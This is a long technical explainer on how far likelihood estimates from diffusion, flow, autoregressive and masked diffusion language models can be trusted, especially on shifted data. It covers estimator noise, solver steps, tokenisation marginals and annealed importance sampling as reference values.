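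*Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a variance of around 1.8 million at each time step on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian probes, which is a standard deviation of about 1,340. Time runs from 0 to 1 in the model, so with 1,000 equal steps and a new probe at each, the errors would partly cancel and leave a standard deviation of about 42 nats per image. Programs often keep one probe for the whole path because an adaptive solver needs a smooth function. The errors then cancel less, and the standard deviation could approach 1,340 nats.

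Averaging over 10,000 test images reduces even an error of 42 nats per image to 0.4 nats. A published average can therefore be precise even when the single-image scores used for outlier detection are not. The off-diagonal entries also vary with the input, so a number of probes that is enough for ordinary data may be too few for shifted data.

Averaging over more probes reduces the noise in a log-likelihood estimate, but to estimate the density itself, it is better to average the log-likelihoods before exponentiating. If the error is zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the individually exponentiated estimates average e² (about 7.4) times the correct density.

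### Steps, starting noise and dequantisation

Ai and colleagues show that coarse steps can make likelihood estimates badly wrong. They used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that trains the velocity directly, and Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant within each step. With 1,024 steps, their CIFAR-10 model scored 3.12 bits per dimension. With 8, 4, 2 and 1 steps, it scored −9.9, −24.0, −52.9 and −111.2, which are impossible because the average can't be negative for integer pixel values.

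The gap from 3.12 roughly halves with each doubling of the steps. If that trend continued, the error at 1,024 steps would still be about 0.1 bits per dimension, or about 300 bits per image, so even a reference value from a slow computation needs to be checked with more steps. Adaptive solvers adjust their step sizes to meet a tolerance. *Energy based diffusion generator for efficient sampling of Boltzmann distributions* (2024) sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 10⁻⁵. Such tolerances limit the error of each step, not of the final sum. On a running total of 10,000 nats, a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵ allows an error of roughly 0.1 nats per step.

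The starting time matters because the calculation returns the density of slightly noisy data. Suppose one value in a record never varies. After Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added, the value's average log-density is −log σ plus a constant, so starting with a σ ten times smaller raises the log-likelihood by 2.3 nats. With a hundred such values, the increase is 230 nats. Dequantisation prevents this for pixel values, but it adds random noise that affects the result, so repeated runs should use new dequantisation noise as well as new probes.

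### When the score is wrong

At high noise levels, shifted and ordinary inputs look alike, so the network has seen similar points in training. They're still distinct at low noise levels, so the first part of a shifted input's path can run through regions where the network wasn't trained to estimate the score. Finer steps and more probes then make the likelihood calculation more precise, but they don't correct the model's errors in those regions.

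*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that one score network defines two models, one that generates samples through a random process and one that generates them through the probability flow equation. The two models agree when the score is correct. With suitable weights, the training loss bounds the likelihood of the first model. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) warns that a small loss does not guarantee a high likelihood under the second model when the score is imperfect.

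This is because the divergence depends on the slope of the score, which the loss does not measure. An error of 0.01·sin(1000x) in the score is never larger than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. The survey *Diffusion Models* (2022) cites a bound on the flow equation's likelihood that also requires accurate first and second derivatives of the score.

Hirono, Tanaka and Fukushima (2024), in *Understanding Diffusion Models by Feynman's Path Integral*, analyse a case with exact answers, in which the data follow a bell curve and the network's score is too large by a fixed fraction. Let the data have variance 1, the noise strength be 1, the process run for 10 units of time and the score be 10% too large. The random process then generates a bell curve with variance 0.83, and the flow equation one with variance 0.37. These are the log-densities in nats:

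| Input | True source | Random process | Flow equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 3 | −5.4 | −6.2 | −12.7 |
| 5 | −13.4 | −15.8 | −34.4 |

Even without numerical error, the flow equation's error grows from 0.4 nats at an ordinary input to 21 nats at an input of 5. Hirono and colleagues also estimated, on two synthetic two-dimensional datasets, that adding a little randomness to generation would improve the average likelihood. Their method relies on finite differences, which are impractical for images.

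### How error grows with the size of the shift

Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, prove how error depends on the size of a shift. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance ε, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move the training source's probability to obtain the shifted source. They then add noise for a time t₀ to both sources and compare the noisy shifted source, s, with the model's distribution m at that noise level:

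KL(s‖m) ≤ ε² / (e^t₀ − 1) + learning error.

The learning error measures how well the model fits the noisy training source and does not depend on the shift. The other term grows with the square of the shift. At t₀ = 0.05, a shift of 0.1 contributes at most 0.2 nats, and a shift of 0.2 contributes at most 0.8. Adding 0.1 to each of 3,072 values gives a shift of 5.5, which raises the limit to about 600 nats.

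The bound also grows as the starting noise shrinks, reaching 1,000 nats at t₀ = 10⁻⁵ for a shift of 0.1. The divergence itself can grow too. It is exactly half the shift term when the source always produces the same value, the model is perfect and the shift moves that value by ε. Luo and colleagues also prove that, for small t₀ and small shifts, every method of learning the score from the training source has a worst-case score error at least proportional to ε². In a three-dimensional test with shifts of up to 0.2 in twelve directions, the errors stayed below the bound and grew roughly as predicted.

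The theorem assumes a particular noising process. It also assumes that the scores at all noise levels come from a single estimated starting distribution, a condition an ordinary score network may not satisfy. Luo and colleagues leave open whether practical training achieves these guarantees and how finite solver steps would change them. Like the bound of Manshausen and colleagues, theirs limits only an average, in this case over the shifted source. It does not determine whether shifted data will receive lower likelihoods than ordinary data.

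### What conditional likelihoods miss

Many diffusion models generate from a prompt, and the same calculation then estimates the likelihood of an output given that prompt. Cross and Ragni (2024), in *What happens to diffusion model likelihood when your model is conditional?*, tested whether this likelihood depends on how well the output matches the prompt. They first tested Grad-TTS, a text-to-speech model. A speech recogniser proposed several transcripts for each recording, and they chose the one under which Grad-TTS gave the recording the highest likelihood. The chosen transcripts had 19.6% of words wrong, against 20.2% when choosing at random and 13.3% when choosing by the recogniser's own score. With a stronger recogniser, choosing by likelihood was slightly worse than choosing at random, with 4.7% of words wrong against 4.3%.

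The likelihood of Grad-TTS did improve as the generated voice came closer to the target speaker's. During generation, the score fell from 2.79 to −0.08 bits per dimension (lower is better, and negative values are possible because the data are continuous). Meanwhile, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose from 8% to 19%.

Cross and Ragni also tested whether the image generator SDXL gives a picture of a coloured object its highest likelihood under the correct caption. The caption with the highest likelihood had the right colour 12% of the time and the right shape 33% of the time, both equal to chance. On another set of pictures, it had the right subject 86% of the time, but this fell to zero when they turned on guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence. The tests were small. The colour results are all multiples of one-eighth, so one more or one fewer correct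 colour changes the accuracy by about 12 points.

Cross and Ragni note that classifiers based on the diffusion training bound do well on similar tasks. A score network may therefore contain information about the prompt that the flow calculation misses. Until someone explains the difference, a high conditional likelihood is weak evidence that an output matches its prompt.

### Faster estimates

Ai and colleagues shorten the calculation by training a network to predict the total divergence over a long stretch of the path. With 8 steps, one version gave the same average on CIFAR-10 as 1,024 steps, 3.12 bits per dimension. But for single images, it differed from the slow estimate by an average of 0.41 bits per dimension, or about 1,260 bits per image. That is close to the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs in the variational autoencoder of Xiao, Yan and Amit. The averages also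 match partly because Ai and colleagues stopped training once the average reached the desired value.

*Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar network without random probes. On small images of faces, both methods needed only 4 steps to match the average of 1.75 bits per dimension from the slow calculation. The new method halved the average error per image from 0.24 to 0.12 bits per dimension, which is still about 1,500 bits over a whole image.

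Both papers evaluated image likelihoods on the datasets used for training, so those results do not show how the fast estimates behave on data unlike the training data. The theoretical error bounds of OuYang and colleagues give little reassurance, because they leave out the error from taking only a few steps, and some require a limit on the ratio between two densities. Their paper notes that shifting a Gaussian even slightly makes that ratio unbounded.

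### A checklist

These checks detect numerical faults but not a wrong score. They should be run on the shifted inputs, with the settings that will produce the final scores.

1. Round-trip error: map each input to noise and back, and compare the reconstruction error with that of held-out in-distribution inputs. If a flow's error is much larger or infinite, repeat the likelihood calculation in 64-bit arithmetic before using the result. If a diffusion model's error is much larger, use finer steps.
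2. Repeat-run spread: estimate each log-likelihood about ten times with new probes and new dequantisation noise. The standard deviation divided by √10 is the standard error of the mean, and it should be far smaller than the differences between inputs that matter. Halving it takes four times as many runs.
3. Change under finer steps: keep the probes, dequantisation noise and starting time fixed, then double the number of steps or cut the tolerance tenfold. Continue until the change is smaller than the standard error. For a network trained to take only a few steps, compare each input's score with the original model's slow calculation instead, because more steps may not bring it closer. One version by Ai and colleagues scored 3.51, 1.63, 1.34 and 2.38 bits per dimension with 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

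## Checking marginal probabilities of partial inputs and text

Autoregressive models compute an exact probability by multiplying one prediction per value, without the encoders or solvers of the last two sections. But they can do this only for a complete input, or the opening part of one, read in the model's fixed order. Some uses need a marginal probability instead, which is a sum over everything left unspecified. For example, a chemist may want the probability of a molecular fragment, whatever the rest of the molecule is. A language model that fills in words in varying orders can produce the same sentence in many ways, so the sum is over those orders. Even an ordinary language model can produce the same string of letters from several sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes, so the sum is over those sequences.

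These sums have an enormous number of terms. If 400 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white digit are missing, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, ways to fill them in. A model could write 1,024 tokens in 1,024! different orders, a number with 2,640 digits. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to split their own abstract into tokens for the language model Llama 2.

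Summing over tokenisations is hard because a neural network's prediction depends on everything that came before, so two tokenisations that differ in the first word share no later terms. If each token depended only on the one before it, a program could work through the text from left to right and reuse partial sums, even with a large number of terms. Geh and colleagues prove that the sum is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Probabilistic circuits, a family of models with a restricted structure, allow exact sums and so have no estimator error, but they usually fit the data less well, which means more model error. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues list a circuit at 3.87 bits per dimension and a neural network that handles any order at 2.88.

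### Networks that predict marginals

An any-order autoregressive model is a single network that learns to predict any missing value from any set of known ones. To find the probability of part of an input, a program starts with nothing known, predicts the specified values one at a time and multiplies the probabilities the network gives them. This takes one pass through the network per specified value. The result also depends on the order of prediction. For the earlier pattern of four bits, with the first bit 0 and the third bit 1, the network might give 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if it predicts the first bit first and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it predicts the third bit first. The rules of probability require these results to be equal, but nothing in the network ensures that they are.

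The marginalization models of Liu and colleagues add a second network, M, that returns the log-probability of any part of an input in one pass. A special symbol marks the unspecified values. As noted earlier, M's probabilities for the parts should add up to its probability for the whole, a condition called self-consistency. Checking this over every possible value of one pixel would take 256 passes, so they use the any-order network, C, to split the condition into separate equations:

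M(known values) × C(next value given known values) = M(known values and next value).

Training penalises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Suppose M gives 0.40 to the bit pattern above and 0.27 to the same pattern with the second bit set to 1, and C gives a probability of 0.625 that the second bit is 1. The left side is 0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25, so the penalty is (log 0.25 − log 0.27)², or about 0.006.

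Liu and colleagues first fit C to the data, then hold C fixed and train M on randomly chosen inputs, orders and steps. They separate the two stages because M's outputs do not automatically sum to one, so training M to give the data high probability could inflate its outputs without limit.

Once trained, M took half a second to process a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, whereas the any-order model took 40 minutes. But M's estimation errors can build up, because its log-probability for a complete input differs from the any-order model's by the sum of the errors at every step. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report an average inconsistency of about 0.3 in log-probability. If one step's error is typically that size, 3,072 independent errors would add up to roughly 20 nats, and 3,072 errors of the same sign to about 920.

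They also ran a test in which the correct probabilities were known. Each 32-bit string represented a point on a checkerboard, and nearly all the probability was on the dark squares. A network trained on examples had a root-mean-square error in log-probability of 0.7 nats on the dark squares and 1.6 nats on the light squares, where there was almost no training data. When they weakened the penalty for inconsistency, the marginals moved away from the correct values by a nearly constant amount.

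### Three tests on shifted data

Liu and colleagues tested the marginal network on three kinds of shifted data, using the slow any-order model's estimates as the reference. For the mildest shift, they hid 100, 400 or 700 pixels of handwritten digits and had a model fill them in. The Pearson correlation between fast and slow log-likelihoods was 0.993. Two runs of the slow model with different random orders correlated equally well, so the fast estimate could hardly have done better. But the completed digits are necessarily close to the training data, because the model that filled them in was trained on digits. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset, and in one set of example images the fast estimates were 2.1 to 3.0 nats too high.

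The second test changed only the length. A model trained on 250-character Wikipedia excerpts scored 300-character ones. The correlation was 0.944, almost the same as the 0.945 on ordinary test data, compared with 0.966 for two runs of the slow model. The absolute errors grew, but their spread stayed about the same, so the ranking changed little. A common shortcut for any-order models, which predicts several characters in each pass as if they were independent, reached 0.931 with 10 passes and 0.970 with 20. The shortcut took about 2,000 to 4,000 times as long as the marginal network.

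In the hardest test, Liu and colleagues trained a model on a broad collection of drug-like compounds, then tested it on 1,000 pairs, each with one tyrosine kinase inhibitor (a type of drug) and one organic photodiode (a light-sensitive electronic material). They matched the two molecules in each pair on features such as the length of their written formulas. The drugs have more in common with the training data, so a pair counted as correct if the drug got the higher likelihood. The marginal network was correct for 74% of pairs and the slow model for 79%, with 90% agreement between the two.

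If that agreement means that both methods preferred the same molecule in 900 pairs, they disagreed in the other 100. The slow calculation must have been right in 75 of those and the marginal network in 25, because the slow calculation was right in 50 more pairs overall. Both were wrong in 185 pairs, so the slow calculation would also have made 185 of the marginal network's 260 mistakes. Most of the mistakes therefore came from the model's density, or from the assumption that a drug should always have the higher likelihood, and a more accurate estimate of the same density would not have corrected them.

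### How much the correlations prove

The reference value in these tests is itself a model's estimate. In the second stage of training, the marginal network learns to match the any-order network's predictions, so a high correlation shows that it learned them well, but not that either network is close to the true data source.

The selection of inputs also raised the correlations. Liu and colleagues averaged each correlation over 20 batches of 16 inputs, after screening out inputs with similar log-likelihoods. The minimum difference was 10 for text and colour images, 5 for digits and 2 for molecules. They screened the inputs because the slow model's own estimates vary with the random order and cannot separate near-ties, but this also makes the task easier. If 16 texts were spaced exactly 10 nats apart, their log-likelihoods would have a standard deviation of 46 nats. A correlation of 0.944 would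 then be consistent with random errors of about 16 nats per text, some of them in the reference value, and with larger errors if the texts were further apart. Among texts whose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 16 nats, errors of about 16 nats would lower the correlation to 0.71.

Outlier detection often depends on differences of that size, so the errors in nats matter as well as the correlation. Liu and colleagues warn against trusting the estimates on data far from the training distribution. They add that the marginal network will not be correct on arbitrary inputs outside the distribution chosen for its second stage of training, and that drawing those training inputs uniformly from all possible inputs works badly when the real data occupy a small region.

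Including examples of the expected shifted data in the second stage might therefore be a partial remedy. Because C supplies the target, this would not change the model's density, just as refitting a variational autoencoder's encoder does not. It could reduce the estimator error on those inputs, but C's own predictions there might still be poor.

### The bound for masked diffusion language models

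Masked diffusion language models write text by starting with every position hidden and revealing tokens over several steps. In training, a program hides each token of a text with probability t, for a randomly chosen t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that the exact log-likelihood is generally out of reach because the partly hidden texts are latent variables, but that the ELBO has a simple form:

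ELBO = average over t and over masks of (1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token given visible tokens).

This bound, the ELBO, equals the log-probability of the text along one generation order, averaged over all orders with equal weight. In a text of L tokens, the probability that exactly a given set of n tokens is visible at masking rate t is (1 − t)ⁿ t^(L−n). Multiplying by 1/t and integrating over t gives n!(L − n − 1)!/L!, which is also the chance that a random order reveals those n tokens first and a given hidden token next. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) extends this result to models that mask different positions at different rates, for which some orders have more weight than others.

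The exact log-likelihood under random orders is the logarithm of the average probability, whereas the ELBO is the average of the log-probabilities. Suppose a two-token text has probability 0.04 if the model writes the first token first and 0.01 if it writes the second token first. The exact log-likelihood is log 0.025 = −3.69, and the ELBO is (log 0.04 + log 0.01)/2 = −3.91. The two are equal only when every order gives the same probability. The gap between them therefore depends on how inconsistent the network's predictions are across orders, and there is no reason for them to be as consistent on unfamiliar text as on the training source.

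Researchers disagree about how large this gap is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls the ELBO a tight and effective substitute for the exact value, citing its success in evaluation and training. In *DUEL*, Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026) call it loose. Success in training is weak evidence that the bound is tight, because a bound can be far from the exact value and still improve whenever the model does.

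Even the bound takes many passes to estimate for a single text, since each pass covers only one random mask. Turok and colleagues measured the effect with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions where the answer with the highest estimated likelihood is selected. On reading-comprehension questions from a law school admission test, with five choices each, accuracy was 19.0% with one random mask per answer, 43.9% with 32, 52.0% with 64 and 55.4% with 128. Accuracy was still rising at 128 masks, so even that many passes may be too few for ranking individual texts. Part of the noise comes from the number of hidden tokens, which varies from mask to mask even at the same t. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* describes an equivalent form of the bound with less noise, which draws the number of hidden tokens first and then hides exactly that many.

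Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-Objective Language Models*, avoid most of this computation with a pseudo-log-likelihood. To compute the basic version, a program hides one token at a time, predicts it from all the others and adds up the log-probabilities. They found that a variant was more than ten times faster than random masking and picked the right answers more often. But the result is not a log-likelihood, and it can be far too high for repetitive text. Suppose two tokens are always equal and take either of two values with probability one half. Each token is certain given the other, so the pseudo-log-likelihood is 0, whereas the exact log-likelihood is log 0.5, or −0.69.

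### Exact likelihoods for a fixed rule

DUEL, the method of Turok and colleagues, uses the fact that large masked diffusion models rarely reveal positions at random. Most follow a deterministic rule, such as revealing the position where the network is most confident. Under such a rule, only one order can produce a given text, because any other order breaks the rule at some step and so has probability zero. The sum over orders then has a single term, which a program can find as follows:

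1. Start with every position hidden and run the network.
2. Apply the rule to the network's predictions to choose the next position.
3. Add the log-probability that the network gives to the true token there.
4. Reveal the true token, and repeat until nothing is hidden.

The result is exact for the sampler that uses this rule. Turok and colleagues report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a lower value means the text is more probable under the model. They compared masked diffusion models with an autoregressive model of the same size trained on the same data. Replacing the ELBO with DUEL removed 12% to 32% of the difference in perplexity between the two kinds of model on held-out text from the training source, and 22% to 82% on text from four other sources.

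Each of these percentages is a share of a gap, so it also depends on how large the gap was and can't show by itself that the ELBO is much less accurate on shifted text. The logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities gives the change per token directly. The table shows selected results. SEDD, MDLM and BD3-LM are masked or closely related diffusion models with 110 million parameters. The first two rows use held-out text from the training source, and the others use text from other sources.

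| Model and test text | ELBO perplexity | DUEL perplexity | Autoregressive perplexity | Share of gap removed | Change (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDD, news sentences | 32.68 | 31.51 | 22.83 | 12% | 0.036 |
| MDLM, web pages | 22.98 | 21.86 | 17.54 | 21% | 0.050 |
| BD3-LM, Penn Treebank | 96.81 | 83.94 | 81.07 | 82% | 0.143 |
| SEDD, Wikipedia | 35.98 | 31.63 | 25.32 | 41% | 0.129 |
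| SEDD, medical papers | 45.93 | 39.31 | 48.59 | no gap | 0.156 |
| MDLM, Lambada (stories) | 48.29 | 48.42 | 52.13 | no gap | −0.003 |

The change per token was similar for BD3-LM on the Penn Treebank (a collection of newspaper text) and SEDD on Wikipedia, but it closed twice as large a share of the gap in one case as in the other. The last two sources had no gap to close because the diffusion models already had the lower perplexity. Across all 21 combinations of three models and seven outside sources, the median change was 0.057 nats per token, close to the average of 0.055 for the same models on held-out web pages from their training source. The change varied much more on the outside sources, from slightly below zero to 0.156.

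A change of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 51 nats over a text of 1,024 tokens. The variation can also reverse a comparison between sources. The ELBO gives BD3-LM a perplexity of 60.88 on news sentences from the One Billion Word collection and 61.67 on AG News articles, which makes the One Billion Word sentences slightly more probable per token. DUEL gives 57.98 and 56.73, which makes the AG News articles more probable.

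### Which distribution the number describes

The changes in the table between the ELBO and DUEL reflect both the looseness of the bound and a change of sampler, so they do not measure the ELBO's estimator error. The ELBO bounds the likelihood under a sampler that reveals positions in random order, while DUEL gives the exact likelihood under a sampler that reveals them in an order set by a rule. The same network defines a different distribution over texts for each sampler. In the two-token example, the text has a probability of 0.04 under a rule that reveals the first token first and 0.025 under random orders.

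The sampler can have much the larger effect of the two. On one set of web pages, BD3-LM had an ELBO perplexity of 22.76. DUEL gave an exact perplexity of 21.09 when the sampler revealed one token per step and 106.10 when it revealed four. The perplexity rose because the network predicts tokens revealed together as if they were independent. An ELBO perplexity is an upper bound on the exact perplexity of the same distribution, so a value as far above it as 106.10 must describe a different distribution. A likelihood for a masked diffusion model is therefore hard to interpret without the sampler's rule and the number of tokens it reveals per step.

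Whether DUEL is worth the computation depends on the length of the text. It needs one pass per step, so scoring a text of 1,024 tokens with MDLM took over 1,300 times as long as a one-mask estimate of the ELBO. For multiple-choice answers of about 20 tokens, it took less computation than the usual ELBO estimate with 128 masks. Its accuracy was also higher on all six tasks, by an average of 2.5 percentage points with the most-confident-first rule and 4.2 with left-to-right order. This shows that the exact scores were more useful for choosing answers, but not how close the ELBO was to its own target.

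DUEL does not cover samplers that choose positions at random or change tokens after revealing them. Like ordinary perplexity for autoregressive models, it also ignores settings that exclude improbable tokens during generation. With such settings, a text that contains any excluded token has probability zero under the sampler, whatever its DUEL score.

### Summing over tokenisations

Ordinary autoregressive language models generate tokens from left to right, so there is no need to sum over orders. But they assign probabilities to token sequences, and many token sequences can spell the same string. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be tokenized as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities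 of these four sequences.

Almost every program instead scores only the default tokenisation, the one the model's tokeniser produces. The result can never exceed the marginal probability. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that these scores can add up to less than one over all strings, because the model assigns some probability to tokenisations that the tokeniser would never produce. If the default has a fraction f of a string's probability, its log-likelihood is too low by −log f. For most words f is close to 1, but Geh and colleagues found exceptions. For the invented-looking word "Hypnopaturist", a single alternative had 99.5% of the probability under one model and the default had only 0.04%, which makes the default log-likelihood 7.8 nats too low.

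Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by importance sampling, the method described earlier for variational autoencoders, with tokenisations in place of hidden variables. Their program went through a text roughly word by word, listed up to 128 tokenisations of each word, scored them with the language model and picked one with probability proportional to its score. It repeated this 30 times per text and averaged the importance weights. They tested GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, and the multilingual model BLOOM, with 1.7 billion.

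| Model and text | Default score (bits per character) | Reduction after summing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.942 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.108 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| GPT-2, Twitter posts | 1.961 | 0.031 | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.023 | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| BLOOM, transcribed speeches | 0.902 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
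| BLOOM, Basque | 1.243 | 0.016 | 1.3% |

The gap was usually below 0.5%, but between 1% and 2% for several kinds of text that were rare or unusual in training. Long, complex words seem to be part of the cause. On Wikipedia, the sampling procedure chose the default more than 99.9% of the time for 90% of words, but less than half the time for 0.7% of words, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". The gap also differed between models on the same kind of text. On speech transcripts, it was 2.0% with GPT-2 and 0.2% with BLOOM.

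The effect on outlier detection is small. Over 1,000 characters, the default score is too low by about 31 bits for Twitter posts and 3 bits for news. This exaggerates how much more unusual the posts are than news by about 28 bits, but the scores of the two sources differ by about 1,019 bits. Tokenisation would matter mainly when the texts are much closer in probability, or when the score of a single rare word decides the result.

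### When the estimated sum is too low

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, had earlier found similar gaps with a model trained on news. Summing over tokenisations lowered its perplexity per word by 0.3% or less on held-out news and by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts. But some of their estimates were higher than the default perplexity, which can't be correct because the sum includes the probability of the default tokenisation. On German web text, the default perplexity was 194.0, and one sampling method with 128 tokenisations per document gave 219.6, so it underestimated the log-likelihood by at least 0.12 nats per word.

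The problem arose partly because their program could split a repeated word in different ways within one document. Language models predict a repeated word much better when its tokens are the same as before, so these mixed tokenisations had very low probability. Using one split per word throughout each document reduced the perplexity to 206.9. Always including the default tokenisation as well reduced it to 192.8, finally below the default score.

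Later measurements on larger models also found that the default tokenisation holds most of the probability. Geh and colleagues estimated the sum over tokenisations for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma with 2 billion and the smaller model Mamba. On strings from a set of science questions, the estimate was never meaningfully above the default score. However, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* that importance sampling often severely underestimates the sum on Llama 2 and the newer Gemma 3. The usual procedure restricts the language model to tokens that fit the text and rescales their probabilities at each step, so it can choose a first token that fits but leads only to improbable continuations. In their tests on 1,000 tokenisations of a text, the rank correlation between this procedure's probabilities and the model's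 own averaged between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the model and text length.

An estimator that tends to be too low also makes the gap look small. The evidence that the default accounts for almost the whole sum is therefore strongest for short strings, for which Geh and colleagues could add up every term, and weaker for long texts, especially shifted ones. The figures of 1% to 2% on shifted text also come from models far smaller than current ones, so they are only a rough guide to how current models would behave.

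Pohl and colleagues suggest a safer calculation, in which a program lists distinct tokenisations without generating them from the model, scores each one and adds up the probabilities. Sequences nearly the same as the default, for example with one token split in two, are good ones to list first because they hold most of the probability outside it. Every new term raises the total, which can never exceed the exact sum. Scoring is also much faster than generating, because the model can process all the tokens of a known sequence at once. If the total barely rises as the list grows, the default score is probably adequate, although the list could still be missing a probable tokenisation that is very different from the default.

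*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* instead changes the distribution so that no sum is needed. Conditioning a model on producing only default tokenisations gives every other tokenisation probability zero. A string's log-likelihood is then its default score plus the same constant for every string, so ranking strings by default score is exact for the new distribution. For "Hypnopaturist", the log-likelihoods under the original and conditioned models would still differ by 7.8 nats minus that constant, so a user has to decide which distribution the likelihood should describe.

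## Building a test on shifted data

Each check in the last three sections detects particular faults in one kind of model. A more general test compares a likelihood estimate with a more trustworthy value on data that differ from the training data in a known way. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference value.
2. Choose the shifts.
3. Choose the measures of error.
4. Report the error as a function of the size of the shift.

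### Exact reference values

Comparing a log-likelihood estimate with the model's own exact log-likelihood measures only the estimator's error. Comparing it with the log-density of the true source measures the combined error of the estimator and the model, but this is possible only when the source's density has a known formula.

Exact enumeration works for small models with discrete hidden variables. A model with 20 two-valued hidden variables has about a million combinations, so a program can compute the joint probability of the input with each combination and add up these probabilities, however unusual the input is. With 100 such variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to enumerate. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) warn in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that an estimator's accuracy on small cases may not carry over to hard ones. They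 also warn against treating agreement between two approximate methods as proof, because very different algorithms can return nearly the same wrong value.

### Annealed importance sampling

For larger models with continuous hidden variables, the usual reference is annealed importance sampling, the slow method that Cremer and colleagues used to measure the gaps in variational autoencoders. Ordinary importance sampling from the prior fails when few draws of z explain the input well. The annealed version moves from the prior to the posterior in many small steps, through intermediate distributions proportional to m(z) · m(x|z)^β, where β rises from 0 to 1. For one input x, the program does the following:

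1. Draw z from the prior, and set β to 0 and the weight to 1.
2. Raise β by a small amount d, and multiply the weight by m(x|z)^d.
3. Move z at random in a way that leaves the new intermediate distribution unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.
5. Run several such chains, average their weights and take the logarithm.

As with ordinary importance sampling, the estimate is too low on average. It can be too high by chance, but the probability that it is more than b nats too high is below e⁻ᵇ, or 0.7% for 5 nats. So if two such estimates differ by more than a few nats, the higher one is almost certainly more accurate.

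Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, applied the method to networks trained on handwritten digits. They used 16 chains and 10,000 intermediate distributions, and each move of z took 10 small steps along the gradient of the log-density, for a total of about 1.6 million gradient calculations per image. They compared the results with two other estimates that took about as long to compute. The first was the importance-weighted estimate from the encoder, with 200,000 draws. The second was kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve around each of a million generated images and averages the curves' densities at the test image. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats for 1,000 test images.

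| Network | Annealed | Importance-weighted | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 10 latent variables | 705 | 486 | 409 |
| Variational autoencoder, 50 latent variables | 991 | 826 | 351 |
| Adversarial network, 10 latent variables | 329 | no encoder | 260 |
| Adversarial network, 50 latent variables | 627 | no encoder | 300 |

All of these estimates tend to be too low, so the annealed ones are the most accurate. The importance-weighted estimates are at least 165 nats too low, give or take a few nats of chance error, even though the test images come from the same source as the training images. Kernel density estimation also ranks the two autoencoders in the wrong order. The adversarial networks do not define a usable density by themselves, so Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the networks' outputs, and the resulting figures depend on the size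 of that noise.

An encoder can reduce the computation needed for the reference. On black-and-white digits, Wu and colleagues got about the same result with a tenth as many intermediate distributions when they started from the encoder's distribution instead of the prior. On shifted data, the encoder's distribution may be far from the posterior, so a second run starting from the prior is useful.

### Bounds from both sides

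Annealed importance sampling alone can't show how far its estimate is below the true value. Bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced, adds an upper bound by running the same steps backwards. The reverse chain starts from an exact draw from the posterior, lowers β from 1 to 0 and divides the weight by m(x|z)^d at each step. The expected weight is 1/m(x), so minus the logarithm of the average weight tends to overestimate log m(x). If the two estimates agree to within 1 nat, either one is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats.

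The Gaussian model from the section on variational autoencoders illustrates how the bounds tighten. At x = 9, its exact log-likelihood is −21.5 nats. The table shows the average result of a single chain in each direction, assuming that every move of z draws an exact, independent sample from the intermediate distribution.

| Steps | Forward (lower bound) | Reverse (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −41.9 | −11.3 |
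| 10 | −23.1 | −20.0 |
| 100 | −21.7 | −21.4 |
| 1,000 | −21.53 | −21.50 |

This works at x = 9 only because the posterior has a simple formula. A neural decoder's posterior has no such formula, but an exact posterior draw is still available when the model itself generated the input. The program draws z from the prior and then x from the decoder. Drawing x first and then z from its posterior would give pairs with the same joint distribution, so the z that produced x is an exact posterior draw for that x.

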